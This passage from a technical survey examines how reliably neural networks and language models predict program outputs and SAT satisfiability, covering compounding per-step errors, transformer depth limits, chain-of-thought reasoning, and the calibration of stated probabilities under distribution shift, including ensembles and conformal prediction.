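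| Error rate per step | Success after 100 steps | Steps until half of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete runs about ten times as long. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is such an improvement, but it looks minor on a test with one-step questions, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

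### Where independence fails

Errors can cancel. Suppose a program reads a string of 0s and 1s, flips a switch at every 1, and prints whether the switch is on at the end. If a model misjudges each step with probability e, any two errors undo each other, and the final answer is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ.

When e is 1% and there are 100 steps, this is 57% rather than 37%, and it never falls below one half. Other errors are harmless. If a program prints the largest number in a list, misreading one of the smaller numbers usually does not change the output.

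Programs also differ in how error-prone their steps are. Suppose the error rate per step is 0.1% for half of all programs and 10% for the other half. After 100 steps, a model is right on 45% of them, nearly all from the easy half. If every program had the average error rate of about 5%, the model would be right on only 0.6%. Mixing easy and hard formulas has a similar effect on the tail of a solver's runtimes.

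Chen and colleagues' data fit the simple model badly. In that model, the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) are (1 − e)⁻ⁿ − 1, so doubling the number of steps at least doubles the odds. They analysed 8,721 predictions on 313 programs and found that doubling the length of the run raised the odds by about 5% (95% interval −1% to 11%). They compared runs within each type of question and allowed for how much data the program held in memory.

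This is consistent with the paired results, in which models fail more often when the same program runs for longer. Run length is a poor guide to difficulty across different programs, probably because a long run can consist of one simple step repeated many times.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant during a run, using a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, it receives one word and must add that word's number to a running total, then state the new total without writing out any reasoning.

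All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain an error.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so the decline does not come just from carrying old mistakes forward.

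To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so the length of the text was not their main problem. But they too got worse with more errors in the record. The researchers suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

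Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. It is less clear whether the effect occurs within a single long trace of a program, where each step has to use the previous one.

### The fixed depth of a direct answer

Even a model that made no mistakes on individual steps would have trouble answering immediately. A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel but needs the results of the layer below. The network goes through the stack once for each token it writes, so for a one-token answer, the number of layers limits how many steps it can perform one after another, however long the program would run.

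William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, which here compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority" (1 if most of the inputs are 1). Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, circuits can compute the same answers with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer and a size that grows only polynomially. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

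Tracking the order of five objects through a long list of rearrangements is probably outside this class. The rearrangements might be instructions such as "swap the first two" or "move the first to the end". From ABCDE, swapping and then moving gives ACDEB, whereas moving and then swapping gives CBDEA, so counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough. With four objects or fewer, a few stages of counting are enough, but no such method is known for five.

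This explanation is only probable because it relies on a separation between constant-depth and logarithmic-depth circuits, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes as widely believed but unproven. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still lists strong lower bounds for TC⁰ as a central open problem.

The bound also says little about lists of any particular length. One can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,000 rearrangements to one in ten rounds, and a large language model has many more than ten layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how many basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, Google's Gemma 3 27B could perform in sequence in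 one pass. For a text of T tokens, their upper bound is

11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

or 11,662 at the model's maximum text length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. The true limit may be much lower, but it seems unlikely that a shortage of layers alone explains failures after a handful of steps.

Pairing steps may not help for programs in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems solvable in polynomial time cannot be solved by circuits of logarithmic depth.

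Recurrent networks do not have the same limit, because they update an internal state with every token. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) used such networks to read programs one character at a time. They included only programs that can be evaluated in a single left-to-right pass with constant memory, which suits a recurrent network. As *Universal Transformers* (2018) describes, Zaremba and Sutskever varied the difficulty by changing "length", the number of digits in the program's integers, and "nesting", the number of times the program could combine operations. Training worked only with a carefully designed mixture of easier and harder examples. With that mixture, a network learned to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

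### What written steps add

Writing out intermediate steps removes the depth limit, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. In the example with five objects, the model can write down the order after each instruction. The next pass needs only that order and the next instruction, so it does a small, fixed amount of work however many instructions there are. Execution traces work the same way. *Debugging code world models* explains that recording the full state after every operation turns one long tracking problem into a series of local updates.

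*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, if it writes T steps. Intuitively, it can write the value of one gate at a time and look up earlier values as needed. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

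They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was adding numbers and keeping the remainder, which is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough to tell whether a sum was even or odd. The other three were combining permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. On these, the networks needed many layers or failed completely unless they wrote out the steps, in which case a few layers were enough.

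The number of steps a model writes out has to grow with the problem. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that transformers gain little computational power when the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and much more when it grows in proportion to the length itself. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes that no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a few tokens.

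The same paper points out that checking a complete list of steps is much less serial than producing it. If each step follows easily from earlier ones, a checker can examine all the steps in parallel. This could catch some of the errors in written steps, but it doesn't work if the list leaves a gap that only more serial work can fill.

### Shortcuts

Some long computations have short equivalents. In the switch example, one can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd instead of following the switch through every step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studied machines with a limited number of internal states that update their state after each symbol they read. It showed that shortcuts for these machines are very common, and that some need the same number of layers however long the input is. Transformers trained in the ordinary way also learned shortcuts.

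Other shortcuts are harder to find. Suppose a program starts with 3 and repeatedly squares the number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 35. The results are 9, 11, 16, 11, 16 and so on. Every even-numbered squaring gives 11, so the millionth does too. If the divisor has hundreds of digits, the cycle is usually too long to find by computing results until they repeat, and the known quick method requires the divisor's factors. A predictor without those factors would have to do the squarings one after another.

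A program's running time is therefore not a reliable measure of how much work a prediction needs.

### How many steps can models do without writing?

Recent models can do only a few dependent steps internally on the tasks researchers have used to measure this. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses graphs with several equally long branches extending from a central node. Given the node at the end of one branch, the model must immediately name the first node on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connection between the two ends. A random guess is right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten.

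| Model | Deepest problems solved better than chance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o, after training on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, shown a few examples | 7 steps |

These figures are generous, because a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. With written reasoning, the models that Xu and colleagues trained solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

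The limit seems to come from the solutions that training reaches rather than from the number of layers. Models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but some models trained on five-step problems could then solve problems with up to eight steps. Adding layers to the small transformer did not help. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to do at least 15 steps internally when their training included easier problems.

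Results on the addition task support the same conclusion. Sinha and colleagues named several words at once and asked for the total immediately. Without written reasoning, no model they tested could handle more than six words with 80% accuracy. The models included DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. A sum is easy to compute in parallel, as the researchers acknowledge, so the circuit bound does not explain this failure.

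Models can benefit slightly from extra tokens that carry no information. In the December 2025 post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition maths problems without reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" came before the answer. Earlier studies had found no such benefit in models released before 2024. According to *Ceiling of a Task*, filler tokens allow more parallel work but no more serial steps, so the gain probably comes from parts of the problems that a model can work on in parallel.

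On real programs, accuracy drops substantially on longer runs, but not to zero. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 46% on Chen and colleagues' shorter runs to 33% on the longer ones. Some of those longer runs have hundreds of loop iterations, so the model must sometimes have found a shortcut or guessed correctly.

### How far does written reasoning reach?

Reasoning models can complete hundreds or thousands of simple steps. Sinha and colleagues searched for the most words each model could add up in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. The last column shows the error rate per step at which the simple model would produce the same result.

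| Model | Steps | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably get further. The steps are easier than most lines of a program. The models may also have checked their work, in which case their error rate before checking was higher than the table suggests.

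An older model, GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, reached its limit much sooner on programming problems. In *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), it predicted the output that a problem description called for in two ways. It either wrote code, which a computer then ran, or wrote an informal version of the code and worked through it in words. Up to about 100 executed lines, working through it in words was often more accurate, because the real code sometimes contained bugs. On longer runs, working in words became less accurate, and running the code was better. This comparison used only 76 problems, so the figure of 100 lines is rough. When the generated code was correct, running it always gave the right output, while working through the informal version did so 87% of the time.

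A model can also reach its output limit before it finishes reasoning. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested models on a related question, whether a program satisfies a stated property. For programs of 201 to 400 lines, the accuracy of models with reasoning dropped sharply because they reached this limit before giving a verdict.

### What should a predictor do when it runs out of steps?

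A calibrated predictor that cannot finish computing a program's output should fall back on how often each output occurs among the programs it cannot distinguish from this one, given the work it has done. If it has traced the program partway, these are the programs that have reached the same state and have the same kind of work left.

A predictor that has finished a trace, but may have slipped, should combine its answer with these frequencies. Let c = (1 − e)ⁿ be the probability that the trace contains no errors, and f(a) the share of similar programs that print a. Suppose that a trace with an error ends in an unrelated answer, which follows the same frequencies. If the trace ends in a, the probability that the program really prints a is

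c + (1 − c) f(a).

For example, suppose that 70% of similar programs print "yes" and the rest print "no", and that the error rate is 1% per step.

| Steps | No error in the trace | "Yes" is right if the trace ends in "yes" | "No" is right if the trace ends in "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 81% | 56% |
| 200 | 13% | 74% | 39% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 70% | 30% |

From about 125 steps on, the predictor should assign "yes" the higher probability even if its trace ends in "no". After 500 steps, the trace hardly matters. If the program prints a six-digit number instead, f(a) is tiny for almost every answer, so the probability of the traced answer is close to c and the remaining probability is spread over a great many other numbers.

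As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether language models do this. Such a test would compare the probabilities a model assigns to outputs with how often those outputs occur among similar programs, as the runs get longer. The existing evidence comes from models' accuracy and the kinds of mistakes they make.

Some evidence suggests that models fall back on a default answer, sometimes a poor one. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, a model's accuracy on programs that violated the property fell from 81% for programs of up to 25 lines to 30% for programs of 101 to 200 lines. Its accuracy on programs that satisfied the property stayed fairly stable. The model seems to have answered "satisfied" more often as programs got longer, whether or not more of them satisfied the property.

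In Xu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing on problems that were too deep. A predictor that gave every branch the same probability would also score at this level. But their small transformer first learned to output any neighbour of the centre, then memorised the training graphs when it failed to learn the general method. Memorisation of this kind usually makes a network overconfident on new examples.

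The larger models made a different mistake on graphs deeper than those they had trained on. Most of their wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch, which cannot be right because the answer must be next to the centre. The models had apparently traced the path back from the far end, run out of steps, and output a node they had reached on the way. A calibrated predictor would have given those nodes zero probability and divided the probability among the centre's neighbours.

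## Do the stated probabilities stay accurate when the instances change?

The stated probabilities usually do not stay accurate. A predictor learns them from one distribution of instances, and they can be badly wrong on another. This change in distribution is called distribution shift. A simple formula can correct for a change in the base rate alone, but not for a change in the kind of instance or its hardness. Most studies of satisfiability networks measure how shift affects accuracy, but not calibration.

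### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram displays calibration as a graph. One sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the frequency of "yes" in each bin against the average stated probability. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

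ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |f_b − q_b|.

Here n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b, f_b is the fraction of those whose correct answer is "yes", and q_b is their average stated probability. When a model picks one answer out of many, the same calculation compares its confidence in the chosen answer with how often that answer is correct.

The ECE depends on the width of the bins. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.65 for 100 formulas, of which 85 are satisfiable, and 0.85 for another 100, of which 65 are satisfiable. With bins 0.1 wide, the ECE is 0.2. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the average output and the frequency are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE because each holds few formulas. If a perfectly calibrated predictor outputs 0.5 for ten formulas in a bin, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.12 between the output and the frequency. With 1,000 formulas, the average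 gap shrinks to about 0.013.

A predictor that always outputs the base rate can also have an ECE of zero. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) therefore also reports the Brier skill score, 1 − B/(π(1 − π)), where B is the predictor's Brier score and π is the base rate. This score is 0 for one that always outputs the base rate and 1 for a perfect predictor. *CALIBER* (2026) adds AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

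### Repairing calibration

The standard methods for correcting predicted probabilities adjust the outputs without changing the predictor. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the predicted probability q, ln(q/(1 − q)), by a constant T. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds, or another raw score, by one constant and adds a second. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can take almost any non-decreasing shape, but it needs more data than the other two.

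For example, the overconfident predictor from the first section outputs 0.99 for a set of formulas, 80% of which are satisfiable. The log-odds are 4.6 for 0.99 and 1.39 for 0.8, so dividing the predictor's log-odds by a temperature of 3.3 lowers its output to 0.8.

*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) fits each repair on held-out cases with known answers, then applies it unchanged to a separate test set. The repair depends on how often the answer was yes among the held-out cases with a given output. If only 60% of the formulas that receive 0.99 in a new collection are satisfiable, the right temperature is about 11, but the old repair still changes 0.99 to 0.8.

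A single correction to the stated probabilities can be inadequate even when the instances come from the same collection. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that earlier work found one overall Platt scaling ineffective for program repair. Local scalings, each fitted to a cluster of cases, worked better, especially for revising code after review.

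Better calibration also does not guarantee better decisions. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested three calibration methods on seven models that detect defects and security flaws in code. The methods often improved calibration scores without consistently improving the choice of which predictions to accept. This is partly because temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier, keep predictions in the same order, so a user who accepts the most confident half accepts the same predictions before and after scaling.

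### A change in the base rate

Suppose that a predictor outputs 0.8 for certain formulas after training on a collection with a base rate of 50%. The odds were 1:1 before the prediction and are 4:1 after it, so satisfiable formulas must be four times as likely as unsatisfiable ones to receive this output. In a new collection where 5% of formulas are satisfiable, the odds start at 1:19. Multiplying by four gives 4:19, or a probability of 4/23 ≈ 0.17. In general, if the base rate changes from π to π′, the corrected probability q′ satisfies

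q′/(1 − q′) = q/(1 − q) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Counting formulas gives the same answer. The split predictor from the first section outputs 0.8 for 80% of satisfiable formulas and 20% of unsatisfiable ones, and 0.2 for the rest. In a new collection of 50 satisfiable and 950 unsatisfiable formulas, it outputs 0.8 for 40 of the satisfiable ones and 190 of the unsatisfiable ones. So 40 of those 230 formulas, or 17%, are satisfiable. Of the 770 formulas that receive 0.2, 10 are satisfiable, or 1.3%.

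| Predictor at a base rate of 5% | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Split, uncorrected (0.8 or 0.2) | 0.160 |
| Always 0.05 | 0.048 |
| Split, corrected (0.17 or 0.013) | 0.043 |

Without the correction, the predictor is far worse than stating the base rate. One can estimate the new base rate, π′, without solving any formulas, because the share of formulas given a probability of 0.8 must be 0.8π′ + 0.2(1 − π′). If that share is 23%, π′ is 5%.

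This works only if the distribution of the predictor's inputs stays the same within each class, satisfiable and unsatisfiable. Randomly discarding 18 of every 19 satisfiable formulas from a balanced set would meet this condition. Adding clauses to random 3-SAT formulas also lowers the base rate, but it would break the condition because the formulas that remain satisfiable have more clauses than before.

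The same correction applies to answers without probabilities. NeuroSAT's answer "satisfiable" was right about 95% of the time on a balanced test set. If 5% of the formulas were satisfiable and the error rates stayed the same, that answer would be right 49% of the time. However, if the network's state yields an assignment that satisfies every clause, this proves that the formula is satisfiable, whatever the base rate.

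### Changes in kind and in hardness

No correction formula of this sort works for every change in the kind of instance. Suppose that half of a new collection is satisfiable and the predictor outputs 0.8 for half of the formulas and 0.2 for the rest, as in training. The first half may still be 80% satisfiable and the second half 20%, or these percentages may be reversed. The base rate and the outputs are the same in both cases, so any correction that uses only these must be wrong in at least one of them. Telling the cases apart requires solving some of the new formulas or knowing more about where they came from.

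A predictor's stated probabilities can become inaccurate on a new collection of formulas, because it gives similar ones to many formulas that it cannot tell apart, and the proportion of those formulas that are satisfiable can differ there.

Stated probabilities can become inaccurate when formulas get harder, even if the kind of formula and the base rate stay the same. When NeuroSAT's search fails on a 40-variable formula from a balanced set, the formula is still satisfiable with probability 23%, as described earlier. On 200-variable formulas from the same generator, the search succeeds on under 10% of the satisfiable ones in the same number of rounds, so the probability after a failed search is at least 0.9/1.9 ≈ 47%. If the network still output 23% for these formulas, that estimate would be far too low.

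In this special case, anyone can correct the output without a solver, because the generator fixes the base rate at one half and the assignments can be checked. If the network finds valid assignments for a share s of all formulas, the probability that a formula is satisfiable after a failed search is (½ − s)/(1 − s), which is 47% for s = 5%. This calculation isn't possible for industrial formulas, because nobody knows their base rate in advance.

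### Satisfiability networks on unfamiliar formulas

Li, Guo and Si (2023) made the first systematic comparison, in *G4SATBench*. They generated seven kinds of formula, including random 3-SAT, imitations of industrial problems and translations of graph problems, at three levels of difficulty. Each set had equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. NeuroSAT was right on 96% to nearly 100% of the easy formulas of the kind it had trained on, but usually did poorly on other kinds. Training on SR, the generator of near-identical pairs, transferred best, and networks did better on smaller formulas than on larger ones.

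Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025) then studied more kinds of formula in *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*. They trained networks on subsets of SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables; the subsets differed in some structural property. The table's ranges are taken across these subsets. GIN is another message-passing network.

| Network | Test formulas | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
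| NeuroSAT | SR, 10–40 variables | 93–96% |
| NeuroSAT | SR, 40–100 variables | 65–74% |
| NeuroSAT | SR, 100–200 variables | 54–59% |
| GIN | Random 3-SAT | 88–94% |
| GIN | Finding groups of linked nodes | 49–57% |
| GIN | Graph colouring | 48–60% |

Together, the two studies help to separate the effect of a change in the kind of formula from the effect of harder formulas. In *G4SATBench*, the same type of network reached about 98% on easy formulas about linked nodes after training on them. Its near-chance result on these formulas after training on SR therefore comes from the change in kind, not from hardness. With larger SR formulas, both causes contribute. A NeuroSAT trained on formulas with 40 to 200 variables still reached only 78% on formulas of that size.

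A smaller change can reduce accuracy just as much. Fu and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on formulas with added clauses that a solver had learned during its search. These clauses follow logically from the original ones, so they do not affect whether the formula is satisfiable. The network was right on 99.9% of random 3-SAT formulas with learned clauses and 50.0% of those without. It presumably relied on the added clauses, which made up only a small part of each formula.

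A change in the instances can also make prediction easier. A network trained on random 3-SAT near the phase transition (about 4.7 clauses per variable at these small sizes) was right 95.5% of the time there and 99.4% of the time at six clauses per variable. If the network's confidence stayed the same, it would be too low at six clauses per variable.

*Self-Satisfied* (Serrano, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) applied a transformer to formulas from the 2022 SAT Competition, with thousands of variables. The transformer was about as accurate as earlier systems were on problems roughly a tenth the size. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) generates training formulas that match the target collection's clause lengths, variable frequencies and number of true literals per clause. It builds satisfiable formulas around a chosen assignment and unsatisfiable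 ones around a built-in contradiction, which gives each answer without running a solver. At 250 variables, generating a pair takes 9 milliseconds instead of about four seconds.

The built-in contradiction, which for 3-SAT consists of all eight clauses on the same three variables, could harm calibration. A network could learn to detect those eight clauses, as NeuroUNSAT apparently memorised its three contradictions, and then assign a high probability of satisfiability to ordinary unsatisfiable formulas that lack them. Gal and colleagues report that accuracy and the share of satisfied clauses improve with more generated data, but they do not report calibration.

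Nor do Li and colleagues or Fu and colleagues. Calibration cannot be determined from accuracy alone. The ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so a network that remained 95% confident while its accuracy fell to 57% would have an ECE of at least 0.38. If its confidence also fell to 57%, it could still be perfectly calibrated. The accuracy of a random 3-SAT network transferred well to larger formulas, as described earlier, but that result does not show whether the network was calibrated on them.

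*Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages* (2022) tested calibration directly on a simpler computation, training networks to decide whether a finite-state machine accepts a string. Calibration got worse for both network designs as the test strings became less like the training strings. It worsened less for the design that also learned to predict the machine's intermediate states than for the one trained only on final answers.

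### Language models' confidence about code

Calibration studies of code cover two different tasks. In output prediction, the program and its input determine the answer. In the other, a model judges whether code it has written does what the user wanted, which researchers usually check with hidden tests. The request may be ambiguous and the model has not seen the tests, so some of its uncertainty is not logical.

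In *Open the Oyster*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to predict program outputs and give a percentage probability that each answer was right. Their "ECE" is the average of |outcome − q|, without bins. As the first section explained, this is not a proper score, so the Brier scores are more informative. The last two columns of the table are estimates from their published scores, and assume that each model stated much the same confidence every time.

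| Model and question | Brier score | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, program output | 0.017 | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3, program output | 0.257 | 90% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, program output | 0.477 | 93% | 46% |
| DeepSeek R1, next line to run | 0.232 | 93% | 74% |

The first three rows are for CRUXEval. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the three that reasons at length before answering, looks well calibrated there, but good calibration is easy for a model that is almost always right. When it had to predict which line of a program would run next, its accuracy fell by about 24 points and its confidence by only about five. DeepSeek V3 would have had a better Brier score, 0.21, if it had always stated 70%. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds a consistent advantage for reasoning models on a wider range of questions and attributes it to how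 they adjust their confidence as they reason.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to imagine that their answer was wrong and then reassess it. This reduced DeepSeek V3's Brier score on CRUXEval to 0.194 but left DeepSeek R1's at 0.017. Combining reassessment with Platt scaling worked best overall. They fitted the scaling on four fifths of each dataset and applied it to the remaining fifth, so they measured the gains on questions from the same dataset.

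*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) found that models were generally poorly calibrated on generated code and that Platt scaling helped somewhat. Gros and Devanbu trained a small network on a language model's internal state to estimate which lines of a generated program would need editing, and it reached a Brier skill score of about 0.2. When trained only on code, the network showed some ability to rank likely errors in ordinary text, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated and had to be rescaled.

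### Where the confidence comes from

Besides asking a language model to state a percentage, one can use the probabilities it assigns to the tokens it writes. If the answer is a single token, such as "True", that token's probability is the model's credence in the answer. For a long program, the token probabilities mostly concern wording. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) points out that averaging uncertainty over all tokens dilutes the few that decide whether the code works. If 99 tokens are certain and one is equally likely to be < or <=, the average uncertainty is 0.01 bits per token, although the program may be wrong half the time.

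A third method is to sample several answers and see how often they agree. If seven of ten samples predict that a program prints 42, the probability assigned to 42 is 0.7. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* tested this with eleven models on nine reasoning datasets and found lower calibration errors than with existing correction methods. For generated code, *Code-MUE* (2026) runs the sampled programs and compares their behaviour, since two programs can look different and do the same thing. But samples from one model can share a mistake. If a model always misread the growing list in the earlier CRUXEval example, all its samples would agree on the same wrong answer.

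### Training for calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers and ignores its confidence. A method called RLCR subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward. If the model is right with probability p and states q, its expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p², so the model still gains by being right more often.

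Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on Qwen3-8B in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. They trained each version on either maths or code and tested it on both. In their code task, the model writes a program and gives the probability that it is correct. GRPO rewards only right answers, while DCPO rewards the answer and the confidence separately.

| Method | ECE on code, trained on code | ECE on code, trained on maths | ECE on maths, trained on maths | ECE on maths, trained on code |
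|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.182 | 0.315 | 0.199 | 0.335 |
| RLCR | 0.075 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| DCPO | 0.153 | 0.330 | 0.217 | 0.205 |

RLCR's calibration error on code tripled when it trained on maths instead of code, while its accuracy fell by only five points. Its calibration error on maths hardly changed when it trained on code instead. Rewarding calibration helps, but the result can depend on the training problems as much as a fitted correction does.

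These methods have the model write its confidence as a number, and the numbers cluster on a few values. Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, instead takes the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains it directly with a squared error. On code, CREDO gave 932 usable cut-offs for deciding which answers to accept, compared with 10 to 17 for the other methods. After training on code, its ECE on maths was 0.117, lower than any in the table's last column.

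A model's confidence can also depend on when it is asked. *CALIBER* distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which can depend only on the problem, from confidence afterwards, which can also depend on the written work. Both can be calibrated even if they differ for the same problem.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting points. If B networks output q₁ to q_B, with average q̄, and the outcome is y, then

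(q̄ − y)² = (1/B) Σ (q_b − y)² − (1/B) Σ (q_b − q̄)².

The ensemble's Brier penalty is the members' average penalty minus the variance of their outputs, so it can never be worse than the average member's. The gain is largest where the members disagree, which often happens on unfamiliar instances. (Disagreement between trees plays a similar role in the runtime forecasts described earlier.)

The best-known test under shift is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), which covered images, text and advertising data. Temperature scaling worked well on data similar to the data used to fit it, but much less well as the shift grew. Ensembles did best under shift on most measures. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) measured the effect on small photographs with increasing noise. From the lowest noise level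 to the highest, a single network's ECE rose from 0.102 to 0.293. An ensemble's ECE was lower throughout, but still rose from 0.051 to 0.184.

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. A message-passing network without random labels gives the same output for any two formulas that Weisfeiler-Leman colouring cannot distinguish, so an average of such networks also gives the same output for both.

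### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, however bad the underlying predictor is. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. It needs n solved instances that the predictor did not train on:

1. Give each solved instance a score that is high when the predictor did badly, such as one minus the probability it assigned to the true answer.
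2. For a permitted error rate α, let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Let t be the k-th smallest score. (This requires k to be at most n.)
3. For a new instance, include every answer whose score would be at most t.

The guarantee requires the n + 1 instances to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The proof is short. Rank all n + 1 scores, including the score of the new instance's true answer, and break ties at random. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have each rank from 1 to n + 1. If its rank is at most k, it is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other scores, so the set contains the true answer. The probability of this is at least

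k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee does not ensure that the sets are useful. With 99 solved formulas and a target of 90%, k is 90. The split predictor's scores are 0.2 for about 80% of formulas and 0.8 for the rest, so the 90th smallest is almost certainly 0.8. Every set then contains both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable". The guarantee also holds only on average over instances, so the sets could be right 99% of the time on easy formulas and much less often on hard ones.

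Under distribution shift, the new instance is no longer exchangeable with the solved ones, and its score can be more likely to rank near the top. Suppose someone builds 90% sets for NeuroSAT using solved formulas with 10 to 40 variables, on which it is right about 95% of the time. At least 90% of the scores are below 0.5, so t is too, and a set can contain only the answer to which the network gives the higher probability. On formulas with 100 to 200 variables, that answer was right at most 59% of the time in Fu and colleagues' tests. The sets would therefore contain the true answer at most 59% of the time instead of the stated 90%.

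Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 that weighting the scores can restore the guarantee if the weights reflect how much more or less common each type of instance has become. Weighting does not help with types that are missing from the solved instances, because there are no scores to weight.

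## What can be learned about cases that nobody has settled?

Nobody can directly measure a predictor's accuracy on unsettled cases, because scoring a prediction requires the answer. Researchers can extrapolate from smaller instances or test on large ones constructed to have a known answer, but these may differ from the unsettled instances in ways that affect accuracy. A prediction about an unsettled case can be confirmed only if it comes with a proof that a computer can check.

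### Missing and guessed labels

The answers used for training and testing usually come from a solver with a time limit. In their 2012 study of random formulas at the phase transition, Xu and colleagues had no answer after ten hours for 2 of the 1,000 formulas with 575 variables and 117 of the 1,000 with 600 variables.

Dropping the unsolved formulas would have biased the sample. Suppose that half of the 600-variable formulas are satisfiable and that all 117 unsolved ones are unsatisfiable. Satisfiable formulas would then make up 57% of the remaining 883, and a predictor trained on those would overestimate the probability that a formula is satisfiable. The remaining formulas would probably also be easier to predict, since the forest's votes tended to be most evenly split on the formulas that took the solver longest.

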